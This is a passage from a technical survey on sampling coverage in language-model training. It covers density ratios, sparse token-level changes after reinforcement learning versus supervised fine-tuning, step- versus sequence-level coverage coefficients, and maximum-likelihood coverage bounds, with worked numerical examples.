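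When responses receive graded scores, developers can count any response above a threshold as a success. If they keep the top 1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt, the ratio for each kept response is 100, regardless of its length. Russo shows that raising the threshold can increase the improvement but eventually favors options with erratic outcomes over options with good average outcomes.

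### One successful response or all of them

A target policy that always writes one particular response y has a density ratio of 1/π_ref(y | x) at y. This ratio can be extremely large even when the reference model usually succeeds, because a long solution can be written in many ways and the reference model's probability is spread across them.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write more than a million tokens on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They measured the entropy at each position, which is the average of −log probability over the possible next tokens and is zero when the model is certain. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, but a fifth had more than 0.672, so the average was at least 0.134 nats per token. A typical response of 1,000 tokens with this average has a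 probability of around 10⁻⁵⁸ at most, so a target that always wrote it would have a ratio of at least around 10⁵⁸. If the model solved the same problem half the time, the success-conditioned policy would have a ratio of 2.

Suppose a solution has 100 places where either of two wordings leads to a correct answer, and the reference model picks each with probability one half. A target policy that always writes one particular version has a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while one that keeps the reference model's probabilities over all the versions has a ratio of 1. Allowing more correct paths lowers the ratio only by increasing their total probability under the reference model, so a thousand further solutions with a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ would make almost no difference.

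Of all policies that always succeed, the success-conditioned policy has the smallest maximum density ratio and the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Any such policy gives the successful responses a total probability of 1, while the reference model gives them only p, so the ratio must be at least 1/p for some successful response. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model equals log(1/p) plus its KL divergence from the success-conditioned policy. The second term is positive when the policy changes the relative probabilities of successful responses, for instance to favor a particular style.

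The product becomes large in supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by another model, because the target is that model's way of writing, including choices that don't affect the answer.

### Where trained models differ from their reference

In theory, the success-conditioned policy changes only the decisions that matter for success. Russo proves that the chi-square divergence between this policy's next-token distribution and the reference model's equals, at every prefix, the squared coefficient of variation of the success chance across next tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and lead to success with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the divergence is (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25. If every plausible token gives the same chance of success, the divergence is zero.

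Models trained with reinforcement learning don't follow this policy exactly, but several studies find that they also change relatively few positions. An early example is *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which compared pretrained models with versions tuned to act as assistants. At most positions, the two versions ranked the same token first. The differences were mainly in style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and tuning mattered more for earlier tokens. *Nudging* (2024) also found that the two versions disagreed more often where the pretrained model was uncertain, in models including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b.

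More recent studies examine reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token distributions of trained and reference models at every position in responses to AIME problems, which were generated by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two and ranges from 0 to 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, which is more constrained.

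The main measurements covered only the most likely tokens, which together make up 70% of the probability, but estimates of the full distributions showed the same pattern. Changes were also sparse in Mistral-Small-24B and in a version of Qwen3-8B trained for longer.

Even where the models clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was usually already plausible under the reference model. It was among the reference model's top three in over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Its reference probability was below 0.01 in only about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that the trained model's top token ranked about second on average in the reference model.

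Meng and colleagues then tested whether these differences account for the gain in accuracy. They generated text with one model but switched to the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, counting only switches that changed the token.

| Training method | Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
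| SimpleRL | Trained model's, into reference responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reference model's, into trained responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's, into reference responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Reference model's, into trained responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of switches rose, so the gains came from many decisions. This is fairly strong evidence that the remaining tokens matter little for accuracy, at least on this kind of problem.

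The studies disagree somewhat about where the changes occur. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* places them at points of high entropy, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) predicted them from the reference model alone. In its best case, ranking positions by the reference model's confidence placed a position among the 10% with the largest KL divergence above a randomly chosen other position 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy matched or improved the results of training on all tokens. But Meng's team found that DAPO also overrides some confident predictions, while SimpleRL does so less. Such changes can make the ratio very large. Where the entropy is below 0.01, all the alternatives to the most likely token together have a probability of at most about 0.0013, so a policy that always picks one of them has a ratio above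 700 at that token.

Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions than reinforcement learning does. Meng's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 responses from another model and found higher divergence throughout the response. *SRFT* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) also report larger shifts from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning. This may be because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match a particular way of writing, while reinforcement learning only requires it to reach a correct answer, but the training data in such comparisons often differ too.

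### What sparse changes add up to

A response with few changed positions can still have a large density ratio. Meng and colleagues did not report the total KL divergence, but a minimum can be calculated from their switching experiment. With DAPO, the mixed policy used the trained model at about 410 positions per response, each with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.08. The KL divergence is always at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence divided by log 2, so each of these positions contributes at least 0.115 nats. The total is therefore at least 47 nats, so exp(KL) is more than 10²⁰. For SimpleRL, the same calculation with 75 positions and a threshold of 0.03 gives a minimum of only about 3 nats.

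By comparison, if the reference model solves a problem once in 32 attempts, the success-conditioned policy is only log 32, or about 3.5 nats, away from it. The DAPO model seems to move much further than success alone requires on such problems. The excess probably comes partly from changes in how it writes and partly from problems that the reference model almost never solves.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, then measured the KL divergence between each version and the original. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after supervised fine-tuning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

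These figures are almost certainly averages per token. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.4% to 87.8%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.18 nats over the whole response, more than the reported 0.084. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.084 nats per token adds up to 84 nats, compared with 372 for supervised fine-tuning. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL-regularized optimum can be 84 nats from its reference only if β is below about 0.012.

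Positions with little change also add to the sum. Three thousand positions with 0.003 nats each add 9 nats, although each would look close to zero in a histogram. Meng and colleagues prove a related bound. If a mixed policy copies the trained model wherever their KL divergence exceeds a threshold, its remaining distance from the trained model is at most the threshold times the average number of positions where it doesn't copy. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and 3,000 such positions, the bound is 30 nats, though the researchers expect the actual distance to be much lower.

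How the total grows with length depends on whether longer responses contain more changed positions. If 5% of positions contribute 0.3 nats each and the others contribute nothing, the total is 15 nats at 1,000 tokens and 150 at 10,000. The ratio still grows exponentially, but more slowly than if every token had changed. It would stop growing only if the additional tokens included no changed positions. Meng's measurements don't support that extreme, because large differences appeared throughout the response, although the average divergence was highest near the start and lower in the middle.

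Sparse changes also make log w less predictable. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) finds that a tiny fraction of tokens accounts for most of the disagreement between a reference model and a reasoning model. When a few positions dominate the sum, log w can vary a lot between responses, and exp(KL) is a less reliable estimate of the number of samples needed.

The size of individual changes also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) studied the RLRT method on problems that the reference model solved at most twice in eight attempts. At positions where the trained and reference models differed strongly, RLRT made tokens with a reference probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as the other methods did. If the trained model gives such a token a probability of at least one half, the token's ratio is over 500. Four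 such tokens in a response bring the product above 6 × 10¹⁰, even if the two models give every other token the same probability.

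## Covering each step versus covering whole responses

The sequence ratio grows with length because it compares the probabilities of entire responses. Much of reinforcement-learning theory uses a smaller quantity, which compares how often two policies reach a given situation and take a given action there. Using this quantity can eliminate the exponential growth in games and robotics, but it usually doesn't help with text, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. Restricting what the reward can depend on is more useful for text.

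### Two coverage coefficients

Reinforcement learning describes a task through states and actions. A state holds the information that matters for what happens next, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, and an action is a move. Let d_π(h, s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. The step coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of these probabilities:

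C_step = max over h, s, a of d_π(h, s, a) / d_ref(h, s, a)

C_step never exceeds the sequence coverage coefficient, C_seq. The probability d_π(h, s, a) is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that pass through s and take action a there, and the ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest ratio between matching terms.

C_seq can be exponentially larger than C_step. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) state in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that for any C and H, there is a task of H steps in which C_step is C and C_seq is C^H. The construction in their proof makes C_seq infinite, because its data never contain the target's sequence, but a simpler one gives the stated values. Suppose a task has a single state, the target always takes action 1, and the reference takes action 1 with probability 1/C at each step, independently of the other steps. The ratio is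 C at every step and C^H for the whole sequence. With C = 2 and H = 1,000, C_step is 2 and C_seq is about 10³⁰¹.

The earlier two-token example behaves the same way if the state records only the position in the response. C_step is then 1.2 at any length, while C_seq is 1.2^H.

### Learning step rewards from totals

A guarantee that depends on C_step seems natural when the data include a reward after every step, which is called process supervision. Language models more often receive outcome supervision, a single score for the whole response. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines whether the guarantee must depend on C_seq when a learner has only these total scores.

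In this setting, the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a sum of unknown step rewards r(s, a). The learner has n sequences from the reference policy, each with its total reward, and a finite set R of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose totals have the smallest squared error on this data. The fitted totals will be accurate on the reference policy's sequences, but it is harder to show that they are also accurate on the target policy's sequences. The direct argument bounds the squared error on the target's sequences by C_seq times the squared error on the reference's.

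Their first theorem replaces C_seq with C_step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward misjudges the average total of any policy π by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C_step · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidates. A learner can therefore fit step rewards on half of the data, use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and run an algorithm designed for process supervision. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the likely reason is the algorithms used with outcome supervision and not a shortage of information in the totals.

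The reduction is exponential, but the number of sequences required is still large. With 1,000 steps, C_step = 1.2, a million candidates and δ = 0.01, reaching an error of 0.1 requires about 2 × 10¹² sequences, and the constants in the proof multiply that by about 100,000. This is far too many for a training budget, so the theorem mainly describes how the difficulty grows.

### Why hidden errors cancel

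A fitted reward can get every total right while getting the individual steps wrong. For example, it might overrate the first step by 0.3 and underrate the second by 0.3. These errors cancel in the total, but they might not if the target combines steps in a new way.

If a response has two steps with two possible actions each, and the reference chooses each action by a fair coin flip, all four pairs of actions appear in the data. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the fitted rewards for the first and second steps. If the total rewards are right for the pairs (1,1) and (2,1), then e₁(1) + e₂(1) = 0 and e₁(2) + e₂(1) = 0, so e₁ is the same for both actions. By the same reasoning, e₂ is also constant. The two constants cancel for every pair, so no policy can exploit the way the fitted rewards divide the total between the steps, even though that division may be wrong.

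The general proof, which Jia and colleagues call the change of trajectory measure lemma, extends this reasoning to many states. Suppose the reference's next action depends only on the current state. Then, among sequences that pass through a state s, the part before s is independent of the part after it. If the accumulated error before s varied a lot, the later errors could not offset that variation, so some totals would be wrong, contradicting the good fit. The accumulated error on arrival at s must therefore be nearly a constant, g(s).

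A step from s to s′ then has an error of about g(s′) − g(s). Along any path, including one that only the target takes, these differences add up to almost zero, much as the intermediate soft values cancelled in the formula for the KL-regularized optimum. The argument fails at states where the accumulated error is not nearly constant, but the reference rarely visits them, and the target visits them at most C_step times as often. For any η, this gives

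P_π(error in total ≥ η) ≤ 33 · H · C_step · P_ref(error in total ≥ η/(15H))

The H outside the probability comes from the fact that any of the H steps could reach a bad state. The H inside accounts for small deviations that accumulate over the sequence. Converting this into a bound on the mean squared error squares the inner H, so the two factors together give H³. Taking the square root gives the H^(3/2) in the theorem.

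### When logged actions depend on earlier ones

Zhan and colleagues prove an apparently opposite result. For comparisons between pairs of sequences, with rewards that add up over steps, they show that a bound on C_step does not guarantee learning. In the worst case, any learner's expected shortfall stays above a constant multiple of the smaller of C − 1 and 1, where C is the bound on C_step. This limit does not depend on the amount of data, so collecting more would not help.

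The construction can be simplified to two steps, with data that contain only the action pairs (1,2) and (2,1). Reward A gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 at each step. Reward B swaps these values.

| Actions | Total under reward A | Total under reward B | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 | 0 | No |
| (1,2) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (2,2) | 0 | 2 | No |

Every logged pair has a total of 1 under both rewards, so neither scores nor comparisons can distinguish A from B. Any policy's average totals under A and B add up to 2, while the best policy for each reward has a total of 2. Whichever policy the learner chooses will therefore be at least 1 below the best under one of the rewards. Yet if the two logged pairs are equally common, each action appears half the time at each step, and C_step is only 2 for a target that always plays (1,1).

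Zhan's construction does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Their proof requires the reference's actions to depend only on the current state, which makes the past and the future independent given that state. In Zhan's construction, the state never changes, but the last action is always the opposite of the one before it. The logged actions therefore depend on history that the state omits, so errors can cancel in the data and add up elsewhere.

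Including the previous action in the state resolves the conflict. The second step of (1,1) is then "action 1 after action 1", which never occurs in the data, so C_step is infinite and the theorem of Jia and colleagues gives no guarantee. The proof does not require this of the target, whose actions may depend on the whole history. It uses only how often the target visits each state and action.

Zhan and colleagues suggested that a guarantee based on C_step would need a further assumption, for example about the structure of the reward. Assuming that the reward is a sum over steps is not enough, since this is already true in their counterexample. Jia and colleagues add an assumption about the data.

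Pooling data from different policies can easily violate the condition that each action depends only on the current position. Suppose one policy always plays (1,2) and another always plays (2,1). Each follows a fixed rule for its current position, but mixing their outputs produces exactly the dataset in the counterexample, where the first action predicts the second because it reveals which policy is acting. The same could happen when developers combine responses from several models and treat the mixture as one reference policy.

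### Why text gains nothing

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the entire prefix, so the safe choice is to use the prefix as the state. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines states this way for a single response. Every model's actions then depend only on the current state, and the assumption about the data holds automatically.

When the state records the prefix, C_step equals C_seq. Reaching the last state and taking the last action means writing the whole response, so that state and action have probability π(y | x) under the target and π_ref(y | x) under the reference. The largest ratio at the last step is therefore C_seq, and C_step can't be larger. In the two-token example, at 1,000 tokens, C_step rises from 1.2 when the state records only the position to 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ when it records the prefix.

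The theorem of Jia and colleagues is then worse than the direct argument, because it has the same coefficient and an extra factor of H^(3/2). Replacing the maximum with another measure doesn't help either. At the last step, the two distributions over states and actions are the distributions over complete responses, so their second moments, KL divergences and coverage profiles also match those for complete responses.

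Scoring every token would not remove the problem. Jia and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that even a learner that sees step rewards needs, in the worst case, about C_step/ε² sequences to come within ε of the best policy. If prefixes are states, the important reward may be on the last token of a response that the reference model almost never generates, and scores for other responses may provide no information about it. Outcome and process supervision are still equivalent for text, but only because both can need a number of sequences that scales with C_seq in the worst case.

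### Which prefixes can merge

C_step can be smaller than C_seq only if different prefixes lead to the same state. That shared state must still determine the reference's next-token probabilities, and the reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on one state and action.

Suppose the reward in the two-token example depends only on whether the number of A's is even. The state can then record whether the count so far is even or odd. The target and the reference visit these two states at similar rates, and C_step is 1.44 at any length. It reaches that value at the second step, where the target is 1.2 times as likely as the reference to have already written an A and 1.2 times as likely to write another.

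Suppose that the state records the exact number of A's. This merges the 2⁹⁹⁹ prefixes at the last of 1,000 steps into 1,000 states, but C_step is still 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰. Prefixes with the same number of A's have the same density ratio, so merging them leaves the ratio unchanged. Merging lowers the coefficient only if prefixes with high density ratios share a state with prefixes that have lower ones.

Real text rarely meets these conditions exactly. Two drafts of half a proof may establish the same facts, so a mathematician could continue from either in the same way. But because the wording differs, a language model will usually assign somewhat different probabilities to the next token after each draft. Treating the drafts as one state then violates the assumption about the data, and the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not cover merging states that are only approximately equivalent. Merged states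 are more plausible when a model uses tools, and different sequences of actions can return files or programs to the same condition, as a later section discusses.

### The claim for direct preference optimization

Jia and colleagues also apply their lemma to DPO, whose implicit reward is β log w(y) plus a constant for each prompt. Since log w is a sum over steps, the error in this reward is a sum as well, and the lemma applies. They bound the distance from the best regularized objective by a constant times

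H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √(C_step · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here V is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that DPO can choose from, and C_step is taken at its largest value over those policies. The paper describes the result as potentially an exponential improvement over analyses based on C_seq.

At the token level, C_step essentially reduces to C_seq, because the last state contains the whole sequence. C_step improves on C_seq in settings such as robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position.

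Even there, another assumption limits the gain. The theorem requires |log w| to be at most V/β for every policy and every sequence, so C_seq can't exceed exp(V/β), or about 22,000 when V = 1 and β = 0.1. Any exponential saving is therefore exponential in V/β and not directly in length. The bound based on C_step also has a factor of H³ in the number of samples. This factor exceeds 22,000 for sequences of more than 28 steps, so at these values of V and β, ignoring constants, a bound based on C_seq would be better for such sequences even if C_step were 1.

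The factor e^(2V) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When two rewards are far apart, labelers almost always choose the higher one, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices. If each step adds a fixed amount to V, this factor grows exponentially with length, even when coverage is perfect. Zhan and colleagues find a similar factor and analyze a way to avoid it by having labelers compare two next actions from the same state. The relevant range is then how much one action can change the best achievable outcome, which may stay small when V is large. This method also requires the data to cover the states that the best policy visits, which in text are again prefixes.

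Yuan and colleagues simplified the proof of the lemma and report better factors of H. They used it to analyze Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), a training method that treats the model's raw outputs for each token as estimates of future reward. A traditional method would penalize inconsistencies between these estimates at each token. TBRM adds the inconsistencies over the response before squaring, so the intermediate terms cancel and leave

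(log w_θ(y) + V_θ(x) − r(x, y)/β)²

where w_θ is the sequence ratio of the model in training and V_θ(x) is its estimate for the prompt, in units of β. For the KL-regularized optimum this expression is zero on every response, by the formula for its sequence ratio in the previous section.

TBRM uses no importance weights, and its convergence guarantee allows data from any policy, but coverage still matters. A small squared error on the logged responses generally guarantees nothing about responses that the data almost never contain, and when states are prefixes, the lemma's coefficient is C_seq. Yuan and colleagues report that TBRM consistently outperformed two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, on six sets of mathematics problems, beating GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Those comparisons measure accuracy and computing resources, not how TBRM depends on coverage.

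### What a total can conceal

More recent work determines how much information the totals lose when states do merge. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, developed an algorithm that fits step rewards to noisy totals and deliberately chooses pessimistic estimates where the data are thin. Apart from logarithmic factors, its shortfall is at most on the order of

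H² · √(C_step / n)

where C_step concerns only the best policy and not every policy under consideration. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H²/√n in general, even when C_step is at most 2, each step offers two actions and every action has a predictable effect. The difficulty in those cases comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number. They estimate the price, compared with seeing each reward, at one additional factor of H, and they obtain the same dependence on H and C_step for comparisons.

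The H² here and the H^(3/2) of Jia and colleagues use different reward scales. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so the total can reach H, while Jia and colleagues cap the total at 1. Dividing all rewards by H would turn H² into H, but the settings would still differ, because Jia and colleagues let a single step carry the whole reward and assume totals without noise. On Ren and Xie's scale, getting within 10% of the maximum total takes on the order of 100 · H² · C_step sequences, or 10⁸ · C_step for 1,000 steps.

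These results depend on the total being a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so the total is a product of zeros and ones. They prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H sequences, even when effects are predictable and C_step is constant.

A password of H binary digits illustrates the problem. The reference picks each digit uniformly at random, and the state records only the position, so C_step is 2 for a target that always outputs the password. But a guess with any wrong digit scores zero, however many of its digits are right. With 30 digits, the data contain a success about once in a billion sequences, and each failure before then rules out only one guess.

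The product becomes a sum if the state also records whether all digits so far are right, because the reward can then be given for a correct last digit when all earlier digits are right. However, the reference reaches that state and writes the correct last digit with probability 2^(−H), while the target always does. C_step is therefore 2^H, which is also the sequence ratio of the success-conditioned policy.

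Other rules for combining step rewards fall between a sum and a product. Ren and Xie identify a class of rules for which learning takes a polynomial number of sequences, as long as differences between step rewards show up in the total and in the estimates of future reward.

### Coverage relative to a reward class

C_seq allows for reward errors on any response. If the form of the reward is partly known, many of those errors are impossible. Zhan and colleagues use this in a coefficient that depends on the reward class, which is the set of candidate rewards. The coefficient doesn't require defining a state, so it applies directly to text.

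For each candidate r, let e(y) be the difference between the true reward of y and the reward that r assigns to it. When the data consist of pairs of reference responses, the coefficient is

C_r = max over r of (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]) / √(E[(e(y) − e(y′))²])

where y and y′ in the denominator are independent responses from the reference, and C_r is zero if no candidate gives a positive value. The numerator is a candidate's error about how much better the target is than the reference. The denominator is the size of its errors on the comparisons in the data. C_r is large if some candidate looks almost perfect in the data and is badly wrong about the target.

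Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the product of C_r², a measure of the size of the reward class, and a factor for the information in each comparison. Their algorithm keeps every reward that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement over the data across all the rewards it kept. They note that choosing this policy is computationally hard in general.

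C_r² is never more than C_seq, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the reference writes each of H tokens as 0 or 1 with a fair coin, and the target writes only ones. The reward is θ times the fraction of ones, where θ is an unknown constant. A candidate with the wrong θ has an error proportional to the fraction of ones. That fraction is 1 for the target and averages 1/2 for the reference, so the numerator is proportional to 1/2. The fraction has a variance of 1/(4H) under the reference, so the difference between two responses has a variance of 1/(2H). Therefore

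C_r² = (1/2)² / (1/(2H)) = H/2

At H = 1,000, C_r² is 500, while the sequence ratio is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The reference never comes close to writing only ones, but the small variations among its responses are enough to estimate θ. Because the form of the reward is known, θ then gives the reward for the all-ones response as well.

Each comparison still provides little information. Two reference responses typically differ by about 0.022 in their fraction of ones, so if θ is near 1, labelers prefer the better response only about 50.6% of the time. Estimating the target's advantage over the reference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200,000 comparisons. Collecting that many is expensive but possible, and the number needed grows only in proportion to H.

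The saving shrinks as the reward class becomes more flexible. The table gives C_r² for the same reference and target at H = 1,000, assuming the class allows small changes in any direction around the true reward.

| Possible rewards | C_r² |
|---|---|
| Unknown constant times the fraction of ones | 500 |
| A separate weight for each position | 500 |
| Weights for positions and pairs of positions | 250,250 |
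| Weights for positions, pairs and triples | 8.3 × 10⁷ |
| Any function of the response | 5.4 × 10³⁰⁰ |
| Unknown constant for the all-ones response, zero for others | 5.4 × 10³⁰⁰ |

If each position has its own weight, C_r² stays at 500, but the learner must estimate 1,000 unknowns instead of one, so the measure of class size rises. Including pairs and triples of tokens lets the reward depend on how tokens combine, and the coefficient then rises quickly.

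The last row has only one unknown, like the first, but there is no saving. Candidates in that class differ only on a response that the reference writes with probability 2^(−1000), so the data contain practically no evidence for telling them apart. The number of unknowns therefore doesn't determine C_r on its own. It matters more whether candidates that disagree about the target also disagree about typical reference responses.

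C_r also detects the failure in the two-step counterexample. Rewards A and B agree on every logged pair but differ by 2 on (1,1). If both rewards are possible, the denominator of C_r is zero and C_r is infinite, although C_step is 2.

C_r can be small when the reward depends only on correctness. Suppose the reward is an unknown constant for correct answers and zero otherwise, and that the reference succeeds with probability p while the target always succeeds. Then C_r² is (1 − p)/(2p), or 9.5 for a success rate of 5%. The value is the same for a target that always writes one particular correct solution, even if its sequence ratio is 10⁵⁸, because every reward in this class treats all correct answers equally. This is a strong assumption, since the learner must already know which answers are correct and be missing only the size of the reward.

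The size of C_r is harder to judge for a learned reward model. A large neural network can represent rewards that depend on intricate combinations of tokens, which suggests a large C_r, but training may favor simpler rewards that generalize well beyond the data. Zhan's coefficient doesn't reflect such a preference because it is defined over every reward function in the class.

A small C_r also concerns only what the learner can infer about the reward. In the fraction-of-ones example, anyone who knows that θ is positive knows that the best response is all ones, but someone who can only sample complete responses from the reference would still need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws to produce it. The section on searching from partial responses discusses this problem.

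## Whether next-token training loses coverage on longer responses

Developers produce a reference model by training a network to predict the next token of existing text. If that training covered long responses less well than short ones, every method that samples from the model would have the same problem. Current theory suggests that, as long as some available model matches the data exactly, coverage depends mainly on how many tokens are hard to predict and little on length itself. If no available model matches, coverage can worsen quickly as responses get longer.

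Here the target policy is the data distribution π_D, which produced the n training responses, and the trained model replaces the reference model. The training objective is to maximize the total log probability of these responses. Each response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so next-token prediction is equivalent to maximum likelihood for whole responses.

### The argument that length does harm

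The best-known worry is that a slight chance of error at each token accumulates exponentially over a response, as in the earlier example of a model that gets each step right with probability 0.99. This argument takes the error rate as given. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe it in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* and add that training may also fail to teach a model to plan. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) treat next-token training as a form of imitation learning. They expect the error growth seen in practice to come from the architecture, the data or the optimization rather than the objective itself.

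*The Coverage Principle* makes the pessimistic argument more precise before showing where it fails. In its example, a response is a string of H tokens, each +1 or −1, and there are two prompts. On the common prompt, every model in the class chooses each token by a fair coin flip. On the rare prompt, a parameter θ between −1 and 1 determines how often the model writes +1. The rare prompt has probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of training examples, so there is at least an even chance that it never appears in the training data. In that case, the data contain no information about θ. If the true value is 1 or −1, the safest guess is 0, which gives an expected log loss on the rare prompt about 0.33 nats per token higher than the true model's.

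From this they conclude that, for any method that outputs a model from the class, there is a data distribution for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. Recomputing the divergence in their example gives about H/(6n), but both grow in proportion to H. With n = 1,000 training responses of H = 10,000 tokens each, the recomputed divergence is about 1.6 nats. The inequality between KL divergence and the coverage profile then suggests a best-of-N budget of exp(KL/ε), which for ε = 0.05 is about 10¹⁴ draws, or about 10²⁸ if the responses are 20,000 tokens long.

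The budget is far too high here for the same reason as in the earlier case of two models that agree on 99% of prompts. Only responses to the rare prompt can have a ratio above 1, and they make up 0.05% of all responses at any length. Longer responses make the failure more severe but no more frequent, and it can lower best-of-N's success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points.

The two measures can differ greatly even for a single token. Suppose π_D writes 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. In 1,000 training examples, 1 has a 37% chance of never appearing. Maximum likelihood then gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the uncovered share is only 0.1% for any N. With several times as much data, the estimated probability of 1 will almost certainly be at least half its true probability, so no ratio exceeds 2. In both cases, with probability at least 1 −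 δ, the uncovered share is at most on the order of log(1/δ)/n.

### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. Let K(α) be the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the class has a close match among them, meaning one whose log probability differs by at most α on every response. If the class contains π_D and N is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model satisfies, up to a constant factor,

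Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · [log K(ε)/n + ε] + [log K(c · log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

where ε can be any positive number and c is a fixed constant. The first part, the fine term, counts models that differ even slightly, but dividing by log N makes it smaller for larger sampling budgets. The second part, the coarse term, counts only models that differ by a factor of about N^c on some response. It accounts for cases like the unseen token, where no amount of extra sampling helps. The researchers also construct cases in which maximum likelihood does no better than each term allows.

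Neither H nor the largest sequence ratio appears explicitly. The best general bound on KL divergence that they know of has an extra factor of the logarithm of the largest ratio, which can grow in proportion to H. Length can still enter through K(α), because the log probabilities of long responses have more room to differ.

For simple models, the effect of length on K(α) is small. Chen and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, which give each candidate token a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the text up to and including that token, and θ is a list of d weights to be learned. The last layer of a transformer works in a similar way, except that a transformer also learns its features. If B caps the size of the features, the bound becomes, again up to a constant,

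Cov_N ≤ (d · [log(BH/log N) + log(BHn)/log N] + log(1/δ)) / n

where the first logarithm counts as zero if it is negative. With B = 1, N = 1,000 and a million training responses, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the expression in square brackets from 8.0 to 13.2. The lower bound on KL divergence grows a hundredfold over the same range.

### Why very large ratios do no extra damage

The proof compares the likelihood of the training data under a candidate model with its likelihood under π_D. Suppose there are 10,000 training responses, and the candidate gives 200 of them less than a thousandth of their probability under π_D. On each of those 200, the candidate's log-likelihood is at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, lower than π_D's. The candidate can have a higher total likelihood than π_D only if it makes up the difference on the other 9,800 responses.

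That is very unlikely, because no fixed model can reliably beat π_D on data drawn from π_D. The proof caps the loss counted on each response at log 4 nats and shows that, under this cap, a fixed model beats π_D by t nats with probability at most e^(−t/2). The cap excludes at least 1,104 nats of the candidate's loss on the 200 responses, so the candidate would have to beat π_D by at least that much on the capped losses, which has probability at most about 10⁻²⁴⁰. We would expect such a model to win only if the class contained an astronomical number of substantially different models, and K(α) measures how many it contains.

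The argument needs no upper limit on the ratios, because a response with a ratio of 10³⁰⁰ only makes the candidate less likely to be selected. A bound on KL divergence has to average over such responses, so it needs a limit on their ratios, and that limit usually grows with length.

### Counting the tokens that are hard to predict

Large models have too many parameters for a bound in terms of d to be useful, and in that case K(α) can grow polynomially with H. Chen and colleagues therefore introduce another quantity, the inherent variance:

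σ² = average over π_D of the sum over h of ‖φ_h − average of φ_h given the prefix‖²

A token that the prefix fully determines adds nothing to σ². Suppose that each token is a choice between two options with features +1 and −1. A token whose more likely option has probability p then adds 4p(1 − p). A response with 50 coin flips and 950 tokens that are 99.9% predictable has σ² of about 54, although its length is 1,000. For autoregressive linear models of any dimension, the expected uncovered share is, up to a constant, at most

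√(σ² / (n · log N)) + B²/n

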